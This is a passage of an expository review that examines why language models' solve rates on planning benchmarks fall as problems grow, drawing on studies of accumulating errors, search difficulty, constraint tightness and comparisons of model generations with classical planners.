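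One of their experiments gives separate evidence that length raises the error rate. They had models split a multiplication of symbol strings into two or three parts, solve each part in its own prompt and combine the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the 50% length from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Under the basic law, splitting would not help, because the same number of steps must still go right. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less because it often introduced errors into correct parts when combining them.

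Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose more specifically that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text, build up until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy also has two parameters, which they interpret as a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It agreed well with the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, with deviations in some cases. They offer this account as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. But four different formulas fit Hou and colleagues' curves about equally well, so a good fit to accuracy is limited evidence for the mechanism Raju and Netrapalli propose.

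### The same steps in a longer task

Comparing the same steps in a short task and a long one can separate these possibilities. Zhao did this with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The prompt lists the numbers to multiply by and add at each step. A 24-step chain is identical to the first half of a 48-step chain, so any difference on the first 24 steps must come from the surrounding context.

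In the first experiment, the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Errors in the early steps were therefore more likely in the longer task, and errors in the later steps were more likely still. If each chain had kept the error rate of its first 24 steps, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would have been about 50 percentage points higher.

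Three more experiments gave the same result on the early steps. The last used a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often in a 96-step task than in a 48-step task.

To find the cause, Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the long lists of numbers but asked for only the first 24 results. Most of the decline remained, so the longer lists did more harm than the request for a longer answer, perhaps because they make the right entry harder to find. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect. Both models are small, and stronger ones may cope better with long lists. But the finding matters for trip planning because each added city also adds stays and flights to the prompt.

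### One box in a corridor

A planning version of this test requires a long plan but almost no search. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced the game to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep moving towards the goal until the box is on it. The paper tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B on corridors from 5 to 100 squares long, with 32 attempts at each length, and accepted only the exact sequence of moves.

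Solve rates declined once a solution took more than about 25 moves and were close to zero in the longest corridors. Monti and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has a small chance of losing count at each square, so its chance of counting the whole corridor correctly shrinks exponentially with length. This does not explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at around 50 squares, which they think may be due to memorization. On longer corridors, models also often repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens, so the output limit contributed to some of the failures.

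Another experiment supports the idea that the models miscounted. GPT-5-mini only described the corridor in a formal language, and a classical planner then worked out the moves, so errors could no longer accumulate while the model wrote out the plan. Accuracy fell more slowly as corridors grew, but it still fell, mostly because the model got the corridor's length wrong. Vertical corridors, which the prompt spreads over many lines, were harder than horizontal ones requiring the same number of moves. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in reading the map, before any planning began.

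La Malfa and colleagues retested corridors of 90 to 100 squares with GPT-5-mini and three models that Monti and colleagues had not tested.

| Model | Without a planner | With a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | about 13% (from Monti and colleagues' data) | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 68% |

Under the basic law, GPT-5's solve rate of 34% over about 95 moves corresponds to an error rate of 1.1% per move, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 78% corresponds to about 0.3%. GPT-5 should then solve about 75% of 25-move corridors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 94%. Nobody can check these predictions against the retest, because La Malfa and colleagues left out shorter corridors, saying that models already do very well on them. Monti and colleagues' results contradict that claim for corridors much longer than 25 moves.

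The scoring may also have affected these figures. If GPT-5-mini judged the corridor plans, as it did the trip plans, it had to distinguish long strings of identical moves that differed only in length. This is close to the counting task it usually failed.

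## Whether the number of cities, people or days measures difficulty

Benchmark designers increase problem size by adding cities, attendees or disks. This also changes several other properties of the problem, in a different combination in each benchmark, and some of these changes can make an instance easier. All three explanations nevertheless assume that ten cities are harder than five, and address only why solve rates fall so steeply in between.

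### Five things that a size setting can change

A larger instance may have a longer prompt, need a longer plan or have a larger search space. Its constraints may rule out a larger share of the candidate plans, and it may have more or fewer valid answers. The table shows the effect of adding one city to a NATURAL PLAN trip, one attendee to a calendar problem or one disk to the Tower of Hanoi.

| | One more city | One more attendee | One more disk |
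|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Longer | Longer | Almost the same |
| Plan | Two more lines | Still one time slot | About twice as many moves |
| Search space | Multiplied by the new number of cities | Unchanged | Three times as many positions |
| Constraints | Tighter | Tighter or the same | Same rules |
| Valid answers | One, by design | Fewer or the same, before any tie-breaking rule | One shortest solution |

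Search space, tightness and the number of valid answers can't vary independently, because the number of valid answers equals the number of candidates times the share that satisfies the constraints. For a NATURAL PLAN trip to have one valid itinerary, its constraints must rule out five of the six possible orders for three cities, and all but one of the 3,628,800 for ten. A larger search space always comes with tighter constraints in these trips, so a falling solve rate can't show which of the two caused the decline.

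### A meeting that gets easier with a third person

Suppose Ana and Ben need half an hour together between 9:00 and 13:00, and Chloe may have to join them.

| Free at | 9:00 | 9:30 | 10:00 | 10:30 | 11:00 | 11:30 | 12:00 | 12:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | | yes | | yes | | yes | |
| Ben | | yes | | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Chloe | | | | | | | yes | |

Adding a person to a scheduling problem lengthens the prompt but can reduce the search. In one example, 12:00 is Ana's fourth free slot and the only one that also suits Ben, so a solver who checks her slots in order against Ben's calendar needs four lookups. If Chloe must also attend and is free only at 12:00, a solver who starts with her slot needs only two lookups, one in each of the other calendars.

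To save comparisons, a solver has to notice that Chloe's calendar is the fullest. A solver who takes people in the order listed makes the same four comparisons as before, plus a fifth.

Solve rates on NATURAL PLAN's calendar problems may have fallen so gently as the number of attendees grew partly because half the attendees have busy calendars. Larger groups include more people with few free slots, which leaves fewer slots to consider. This can't be the whole reason, because solve rates also fell gently as the number of working days grew, and extra days add slots to consider. A simpler explanation for both declines would be that the answer is always a single time slot, chosen from at most 80.

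### Why search is hardest in the middle

Computer scientists know this effect well from 3-SAT, a problem in which the solver must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause is satisfied, or show that this is impossible. Each clause contains three variables, any of which may be negated, and at least one of the three must hold. For example, "A or B or not C" fails only when A and B are false and C is true. Many planning and scheduling problems can be translated into this form.

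A formula with n variables has 2<sup>n</sup> candidate assignments, regardless of its number of clauses, m. A designer can therefore keep n fixed and change only m. Each random clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so on average 2<sup>n</sup> × (7/8)<sup>m</sup> assignments satisfy the formula. For ten variables, or 1,024 assignments, this gives the following averages.

| Clauses per variable | Clauses | Average number of satisfying assignments |
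|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 71 |
| 4.3 | 43 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.02 |

*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) found that random formulas were hardest for a standard search program at about 4.3 clauses per variable. With fewer clauses, there are many solutions, and the program finds one quickly. With many more, nearly every partial assignment breaks a clause early, so the program can quickly establish that no solution exists. Near the critical ratio, where a large random formula is about as likely to have a solution as not, the program has to extend partial assignments a long way before they fail.

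Adding clauses therefore makes the puzzle harder and then easier again, even though the prompt keeps getting longer. The number of variables still matters, because search near the critical ratio takes longer when there are more of them. The ratio also indicates only how hard a typical formula is. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *The Hardest Random SAT Problems*, found the same peak in median difficulty, but also a region where difficulty varied greatly between formulas.

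### Language models on the same puzzles

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five language models using about 5,000 random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and 1 to 11 clauses per variable. One version restated each formula as a restaurant order for a group. Each person was satisfied if the order included at least one dish they liked or left out at least one they disliked, and the model had to find an order that satisfied everyone or report that none existed.

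GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well with few clauses and with many, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region between. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also did worse in the hard region, but it was still more accurate there than the others were in the easy regions.

Prompt length alone can't explain this dip, because accuracy recovered while prompts kept getting longer. But the recovery is weak evidence that those formulas were easier for the models to solve. Most formulas with many clauses have no solution, so a model could score well by answering "none" whenever the prompt was long, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may do something like this. The formulas with more than six clauses per variable were also slightly smaller, averaging 6.5 variables compared with 7.3 for the rest, based on the ratios the researchers list for each size.

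The first problem does not affect the results for formulas that have solutions. On these, the models were more accurate when a larger share of the assignments satisfied the formula, both inside and outside the hard region, except for R1, whose accuracy was about the same whatever the share. If trips behave like formulas, allowing only one valid itinerary made NATURAL PLAN harder for the models of 2024 than it would have been with the same number of cities and more valid itineraries.

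Accuracy also dipped on 2-SAT, where each clause has two variables, near the ratio of one clause per variable at which solutions become scarce. Fast methods solve 2-SAT at any ratio, so the models lost accuracy even on problems that don't require a long search, although R1 was nearly perfect on 2-SAT.

R1's written reasoning on 3-SAT problems looked like a real search. R1 chose variables that appeared in many clauses, worked out the consequences and backtracked when it met a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o continued without backtracking. R1's failures included overlooking one of 48 clauses, treating a variable as still set after undoing that choice, and stopping before it had tried every branch. Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

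These slips suggest that hard searches may lead to more small errors. R1 wrote more working in the hard region, which gave it more chances to slip, even though the required answer was no longer than elsewhere. Errors may therefore accumulate with the length of the working rather than the length of the plan. A ten-city trip could then involve hundreds of steps, even though the itinerary has 19 lines.

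The percentages are out of date, since the newest of these models came out in early 2025. The formulas were also much smaller than those conventional solvers handle, which can have thousands of variables.

### Search space and solver conflicts

A conventional solver can also measure the difficulty of a single puzzle. *ZebraLogic* records two measures of difficulty for each of its logic grids, the size of the search space and the average number of conflicts over 32 runs of Z3, a widely used solver. A conflict occurs when Z3 reaches a contradiction and has to undo a choice. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by making one deduction after another.

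The share of puzzles that models solved fell sharply as the search space grew.

| Model | Under 10<sup>3</sup> fillings | 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

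Solve rates also fell as the number of conflicts rose. Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about ten million possible fillings or more than 20 conflicts. The paper presents the two measures as complementary and doesn't test which predicts success better. Similar curves for the two measures can't show this, because larger grids tend to have both more possible fillings and more conflicts.

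The number of hidden reasoning tokens o1-preview used is slight evidence that the number of conflicts measures difficulty. It used about 400 tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, and the total levelled off above 30 conflicts. But its token use also rose with the size of the search space.

The existing puzzles would make a direct comparison easy, because the 40 puzzles of each grid size have the same search space. If the number of conflicts predicts which of those 40 a model solves, it measures a part of difficulty that grid size does not.

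### Long plans that repeat and short plans that interfere

Evidence from sequential planning also counts against a single scale. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four older models without reasoning training (two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on problems from five domains. A plan checker judged every plan. The table shows the average over the models and six ways of prompting them, with eight solvable problems per domain.

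| Domain | Actions in the shortest plan | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing (assigning traffic to servers) | 3–8 | 55.7% |
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 5–29 | 46.4% |
| Blocksworld | 4–14 | 30.2% |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 9–63 | 30.2% |
| Hospital (placing patients in beds) | 2–11 | 27.6% |

In Gripper, a robot with two grippers can carry two balls at a time. It picks up two, moves, puts both down and goes back for more. Moving ten balls this way takes 29 actions, five for each of the five loads and one for each of the four return trips. A solver that can move four balls needs no new method to move ten.

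Blocksworld plans are shorter, but their goals can interfere with each other. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A solver that puts A on B first has to take A off again, because B can't move while A is on top of it. The correct plan puts B on C before moving A and takes only six actions.

At least one combination of model and prompting method solved all eight Logistics problems, including the one that takes 63 actions, but none of the 24 combinations solved a hospital problem that takes six actions or the Blocksworld problem that takes 14. Plan length therefore does not measure difficulty on a common scale across domains. It could still matter within a domain, since a problem with ten balls may well be harder than one with four. The rates for single domains are also imprecise, with only one run per problem.

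In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) ask models for short logical proofs. They avoid problems with long, repetitive solutions, such as the Tower of Hanoi, which they say mostly test bookkeeping. No model solves the hardest of the proof tasks, even though questions and answers typically fill only a few pages.

### Two abilities that respond differently

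In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether planning questions differ only in difficulty or also in the kind of ability they require. They gave 1,040 questions about planning problems to 11 open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. They used a method from educational testing that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

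A version with two abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. It multiplies the chances of success on the two, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other:

P(correct) = σ(θ<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>) × σ(θ<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns the difference between them into a probability. Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities: operational reasoning, which covers tasks such as working out what an action changes, and structural enumeration, which covers questions such as whether a fact could ever become true. Operational reasoning improved greatly with model size and with written reasoning, while structural enumeration hardly improved.

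The length of a problem's underlying solution is a poor guide to how hard the problem is to reason about. In operational reasoning, questions about problems with longer plans were slightly harder, with a correlation of 0.11, while in structural enumeration they were somewhat easier, with a correlation of −0.28. Both correlations are weak, and most of the questions don't ask for a whole plan, so these results don't show that longer plans are easier to write.

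### Turning up tightness instead of length

In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that planning benchmarks often approximate difficulty by a task's length or number of requirements. Their generator can instead tighten constraints, make resources scarcer, make objectives conflict or make one part of the task depend on another. It covers more than 30 kinds of planning, from staff rotas to emergency response. When a test model fully solves a generated problem, the generator makes another of the same kind with more of the harder constraints.

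The best of the models tested, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, fully solved 63.2% of the 467 problems in the evaluation set. It solved 64.0% of those with the shortest prompts and 50.6% of those with the longest. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as prompt length, since the best score by any model was 80.0% on hiring plans and 53.9% on power dispatch.

GPT-5.4 also solved a smaller share of problems with longer checklists, 63.4% of those with two to six requirements and 40.0% of those with 15 or more. Some of this drop could come from having more chances to fail, since GPT-5.4 met about 92% of individual requirements. If it met each one independently with that probability, it would solve about 73% of problems with four requirements and 30% of those with 15, a steeper drop than the one observed.

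Zhao and colleagues make a good case for varying tightness and scarcity, but they don't report how solve rates change with either. They break the results down by prompt length, number of requirements and kind of task, and they didn't control prompt length when building the problems. Their results therefore can't show that tightness measures difficulty better than size does.

### When days and cities rise together

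TravelPlanner also increases cities and days together. Its three-day trips go to one city, its five-day trips to two and its seven-day trips to three. Because the number of days determines the number of cities, no analysis of the results can separate their effects. An agent that does worse on seven-day trips may have trouble arranging meals and sights for the extra days, planning travel between cities, or keeping more bookings within budget. Five-day trips to one, two and three cities would isolate the effect of cities, and one-city trips of three, five and seven days would isolate the effect of days.

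For the trips in NATURAL PLAN, the most useful experiment would be to give the model the correct order of the ten cities. It would still have to write all 19 lines with the right dates, but it would no longer have to search for the order. If the solve rate recovered, finding the order was the main obstacle, whereas a rate that stayed low would point to working out the dates or writing the plan. Asking only for the order would keep the search but make the answer much shorter. Listing flights to cities that are not on the trip would lengthen the prompt without changing the plan, the possible orders or the answer.

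Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions about whether a fact could ever become true. Giving the model a complete, verified list of what was reachable raised its accuracy from about 57% to 70%. Irrelevant filler text made no difference, so the gain came from the list's content rather than the added length. Because the model no longer had to search for what was reachable, the gain suggests that search caused part of the difficulty. The errors on the remaining 30% of questions must have another cause.

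Tightness is harder to isolate because changing the search space, the share of candidates ruled out or the number of valid answers also changes at least one of the other two. A designer could keep ten cities and vary how many have fixed dates. With every date fixed there is nothing to search, and with none fixed there may be many valid itineraries, so a plan checker would have to score the answers. If solve rates were lowest between these extremes, trip planning would have a peak of difficulty like the one in 3-SAT, even with the number of cities held constant.

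Researchers can use existing logic grids to test the effect of search space size while keeping the answer length constant. *ZebraLogic* includes four grid shapes with 12 cells to fill, and each puzzle has exactly one solution. A grid with two houses and six attributes has 64 possible fillings, three houses and four attributes give 1,296, four houses and three attributes give 13,824, and six houses and two attributes give 518,400. Researchers would still need to match the puzzles by the number and kind of clues. Sliding puzzles allow the opposite test, because a designer can keep the board the same and vary how many moves the starting position is from the goal.

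## Whether the drop moves with newer models, search and more computation

If the drop in solve rates comes from small errors or from tight limits on attempts and tokens, it should move to larger problems when models make fewer errors or get higher limits. It should stay at about the same problem size despite these changes if it reflects a fixed limit on what language models can do.

When solve rates improve, the same fall may happen at larger problem sizes, or each added city may lower the rate by less. A model may also solve nearly every problem in the benchmark, which leaves its solve rate on larger problems unknown.

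### Search with a plan checker

In January 2025, Lee and colleagues changed where solve rates drop without changing the model. Their method, Mind Evolution, is a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes new ones from the best. Gemini 1.5 Flash generates all the candidates, each of which is a complete plan in plain English.

1. The model writes five separate plans for the same problem.
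2. A checker scores each plan and lists its faults, such as a stay of the wrong length or a flight that doesn't exist.
3. The model, in the role of a critic, analyses the faults and suggests corrections. In the role of an author, it then writes a new version. Each plan goes through three such revisions, which makes 20 plans in all.
4. The program picks up to five of these plans as parents, favouring those with high scores. The model reads the parents and their faults, writes a plan that tries to improve on them, and revises it as before.
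5. The process repeats for up to ten generations and, for trips, stops as soon as a plan passes.

The search develops four populations of plans in parallel and exchanges the best plans between them. Every three generations, it replaces the two weakest populations with strong plans from the others. It can produce at most 5 × 4 × 4 × 10 = 800 plans per problem. On the test set, it made an average of 196 model calls per trip, which cost about 20 cents.

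Lee and colleagues compared the method with simpler ways of using the same model and checker.

| Method | Trips solved | Meeting problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Up to 800 independent attempts | 77.2% | 69.4% |
| Ten plans, each revised for up to 80 turns | 74.4% | 62.0% |
| Mind Evolution | 96.2% | 85.0% |

These results are for the problems the researchers used for development. On the separate test problems, Mind Evolution solved 94.1% of trip problems and 83.8% of meeting problems. Using the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro to search for solutions to the remaining problems raised the totals to 99.6% and 98.2%.

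Mind Evolution's advantage over the other methods seemed to grow with the number of cities. It solved 87.5% of ten-city trips, while every model in the original 2024 tests solved fewer than 5%. The development set has 320 trips, and Mind Evolution failed on 12 of them. If the eight trip sizes are equally common, there are 40 ten-city trips, and it would have failed on five of those. It would then have solved 97.5% of the trips with three to nine cities, so the solve rate would still fall at ten cities, but only by about ten points.

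Much of the improvement requires only a checker that can recognize a correct plan. Independent attempts raised the solve rate on trips from 20.6% to 77.2%, without any feedback to the model on its earlier plans. A model with a 1% chance of solving a trip on each attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in 800. The attempts still have to be much better than random guesses, because 800 random orders of ten cities would include the right one for only about one trip in 4,500.

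The list of faults helps too. On TravelPlanner, a slightly reduced version of Mind Evolution solved 91.1% of requests with the list and 76.1% without it. Lee and colleagues didn't run this comparison on the NATURAL PLAN trips. There, a message that a stay is too long may also have helped the model work out the unstated rule about flight days.

*LLMPC* (Maher, 2025) tested a much smaller search with GPT-4o. The method borrows from model predictive control, an engineering technique that plans several steps ahead, carries out some of them and plans again. On trip-planning problems, the model proposes an itinerary, a program lists the constraints the itinerary violates, and the model tries again. GPT-4o solved 14.5% of these problems in one round, 36.3% with up to three, 41.3% with up to five and 44.6% with up to seven. The gains were larger on trips with more cities, but each extra round added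 less. On meeting-planning problems, proposing several plans per round also helped. Fifteen rounds with one plan each raised the solve rate from 52.5% to 59.5%, while nine rounds with three plans each raised it to 67%.

Both methods show that a model that fails a ten-city trip in one attempt may still be able to produce the right plan, but not that it could find the plan alone. Solve rates went down when Zheng and colleagues asked the 2024 models to check their own trips, so the outside checker provided something the models lacked. Newer models don't need a checker on these trips, since Gemini 3 Flash reached 98.4% without one.

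### From GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), revised in 2026 to add newer models, provides the best comparison of model generations. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and elevator control. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model read the task in a formal planning language, along with two solved examples from other domains, and had one attempt per task without tools. A plan checker accepted any valid plan, however long.

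The researchers also ran the tasks with random strings in place of all the meaningful names. This makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Model or planner | Tasks solved, of 360 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
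| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the classical planner could easily be chance. The planner also ran on a single processor core, with a limit of 30 minutes per task, and used far less energy than the language models. But the improvement between model generations is far too large to be chance. In 2024, o1-preview solved less than a quarter of its Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 problems with 5 to 477 blocks.

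The results with random names weaken one of the best arguments that models rely on familiar patterns. In 2024, the best ordinary model solved very few Blocksworld problems once their words were disguised, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 tasks when names were randomized. In its written reasoning, it often recognized four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory might have helped there. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognized, so recognition doesn't seem to explain why it lost so few. It also used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

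Some of the valid plans were very long, including a 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 found for an elevator task. At an error rate of 1% per step, a plan of that length would succeed about three times in a hundred million, so GPT-5's error rate on that task must have been much lower. Long plans are easier to produce when any valid plan is accepted, because unnecessary steps do no harm. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which takes at most four steps per block and almost no search, even with 477 blocks.

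Progress was uneven across the domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and uses them to tighten nuts, while the best classical planner solved 38. In Rovers, which requires coordinating up to 29 planetary vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the actions follow a repetitive pattern. The problem size at which solve rates drop may therefore have increased most for tasks that are long but simple.

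### Sliding puzzles with known shortest solutions

Cheng and Ling (2026) tested much newer models in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, using 4×4 boards with numbered tiles, one empty square and up to three blocked squares. They built 320 boards whose shortest solutions take exactly 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. To guarantee these lengths, they started from the solved board and kept only moves that took a tile further from its goal. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so no solution can be shorter than the total distance the tiles have to travel.

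Each model tried each board three times without tools and had to write the whole solution in one reply. Cheng and Ling score the replies with a product of three measures:

SPE = R × Q × E

R is the share of plans in which every move is legal, and Q is the share of those legal plans that reach the goal. Multiplying R by Q gives the ordinary solve rate. E is the average ratio of the shortest possible length to the actual length, among plans that reach the goal.

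| Model | Solve rate (R × Q) | Economy (E) | Attempts that found a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 0.830 | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0.807 | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 0.745 | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0.558 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.615 | 0.8% |

OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every board at every length. They also succeeded on every attempt at a harder set, with two or three blocked squares and shortest solutions of 50 or 60 moves. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, still shows the drop. The share of its legal plans that reached the goal fell from 80.4% on 10-move boards to 31.9% on 40-move boards. Only 33 of its 422 failures involved an illegal move, but this doesn't show that it kept track of the tiles, because most moves in a sliding puzzle are legal wherever the tiles are.

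The leading models' plans became more wasteful as the puzzles got longer. Astra's economy fell from 0.82 at 30 moves to 0.63 at 40, so a typical solution to a 40-move board took roughly 63 moves. In the harder set, where the shortest solutions average 55 moves, Astra's averaged about 126. None of the roughly 30,000 moves it wrote on that set was illegal. These models therefore track the board very reliably, but they don't find short routes even when the prompt asks for the shortest.

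Whether the solve rate drops thus depends on the scoring rule. It is flat at 100% if any valid solution counts, so any drop would lie outside the tested range. But Astra found the shortest solution, which the prompt specified, in barely a quarter of its attempts on the main set. The boards are also easier than sliding puzzles in general, because the solver never has to move a tile away from its goal to make progress. Failures might return on a harder family of boards.

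### Longer reasoning by the same model

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, including how long they reason before answering. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models at different levels of reasoning effort. Its problems involve Petri nets, which engineers use to describe systems such as communication protocols and production lines. A net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add them to others when they fire. A transition can fire only if the places it draws from hold enough tokens.

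The benchmark has 1,600 questions at each of three difficulty levels, and harder levels have larger nets. Every answer is either a number or yes/no, so models don't have to write out a long plan. Guessing scores about 25%, because half of the total comes from yes-or-no questions.

| Model and reasoning effort | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
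| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 92.9% | 81.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, medium effort | 84.3% | 70.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 90.4% | 81.9% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing on the hard questions with medium effort, but got more than three-quarters of them right with extra-high effort. A researcher who tested only the medium setting could have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to solve them. For Claude Opus 5, however, the highest setting brought no gain on hard questions.

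One of the six kinds of question closely resembles planning. It asks for the smallest number of firings that will put a given number of tokens in a particular place. The right answer is between 20 and 50 on easy questions, between 80 and 110 on medium ones and between 140 and 170 on hard ones. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rates. For comparison, the figures in parentheses are calculated from the first column with the basic law of accumulating errors, using the middle of each range.

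| Reasoning effort | 20–50 firings | 80–110 firings | 140–170 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 77.5% | 48.8% (50%) | 9.0% (32%) |
| High | 86.8% | 68.2% (68%) | 33.8% (53%) |
| Extra-high | 91.8% | 81.5% (79%) | 53.2% (68%) |

The law fits the middle column closely at all three settings. Going from medium to extra-high effort reduces the implied error rate from 0.73% to 0.24% per firing. On the longest problems, solve rates fall faster than the law predicts, perhaps because those nets are also larger and contain more irrelevant parts. The size at which the model solves about half of the problems rose from around 95 firings to just over 155, but the curve still has a steep drop.

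Extra effort can also lower the solve rate. On the longest of these problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 36.8% with medium effort and only 7.8% with high effort. Its limit was 65,536 tokens, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the longer reasoning may have run out of room. Writing more text doesn't help by itself either. When Koussios and colleagues turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's internal reasoning, its accuracy on a sample of questions fell from 54.3% to 25.7%, about the level of guessing, even though it sometimes wrote equally long explanations in its answers.

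To see which mistakes extra effort prevents, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 2,960 wrong answers from all the models by their first error. As effort rose, models less often overlooked a relevant course of events or drew a wrong conclusion, but they made about as many errors in reading the net or updating the tokens. This suggests that longer reasoning helps more with search than with reading the net and updating the tokens accurately. The evidence is tentative because a language model assigned the labels and the sample was not proportional to how often each failure occurred.

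### A higher curve that is just as steep

*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) compares models on 1,000 everyday planning problems written in Bangla, such as arranging clinic appointments, sharing out relief supplies or planning a ferry journey. About a quarter have no solution. The researchers sorted the problems by the number of constraints and facts a solver must use, counting up to 10 as easy and more than 20 as hard. Each solvable problem has tie-breaking rules that leave one correct answer.

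With the same weights, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 30.9% of all problems when it responded directly and 80.3% when it reasoned first. The table shows how often models produced the right plan for solvable problems.

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, answering directly | 37.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning first | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.0% | 69.0% |

Reasoning raised Qwen's solve rates by more than 50 points on both easy and hard problems, but the gap between them stayed at about 30 points. As a share of the easy solve rate, the gap shrank from four-fifths to about a third. The curve therefore flattened proportionally but not in points, so a claim that a curve has flattened should include the measure used.

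GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, missed just 13 of the benchmark's 1,000 problems, even on a low reasoning setting. Only six of those misses were wrong plans for solvable problems, and three of the six met every constraint and the objective but broke a tie incorrectly.

### Where plans still fail

On much larger problems, failures return. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems in which it had to take certain goal blocks out of separate towers and stack them in a new one. The length of the shortest plan follows from a formula:

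C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2(S − 1)

Here S is the number of goal blocks, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b. In the simplest problem of the main set, one goal block has seven blocks above it and the other has three. Clearing both goal blocks takes 20 steps, and stacking one on the other takes two, for a total of 22.

The main set has 33 problems that grow in every respect at once. Gemini found a shortest plan for each of the first 15, which need up to 422 steps. It then failed at 502 steps, succeeded at 536 and failed on all 16 larger problems. In a set where only the towers got taller, successes alternated with failures from about 300 to 620 steps, and Gemini solved none of the longer problems. Each size has only one problem and one reported result, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

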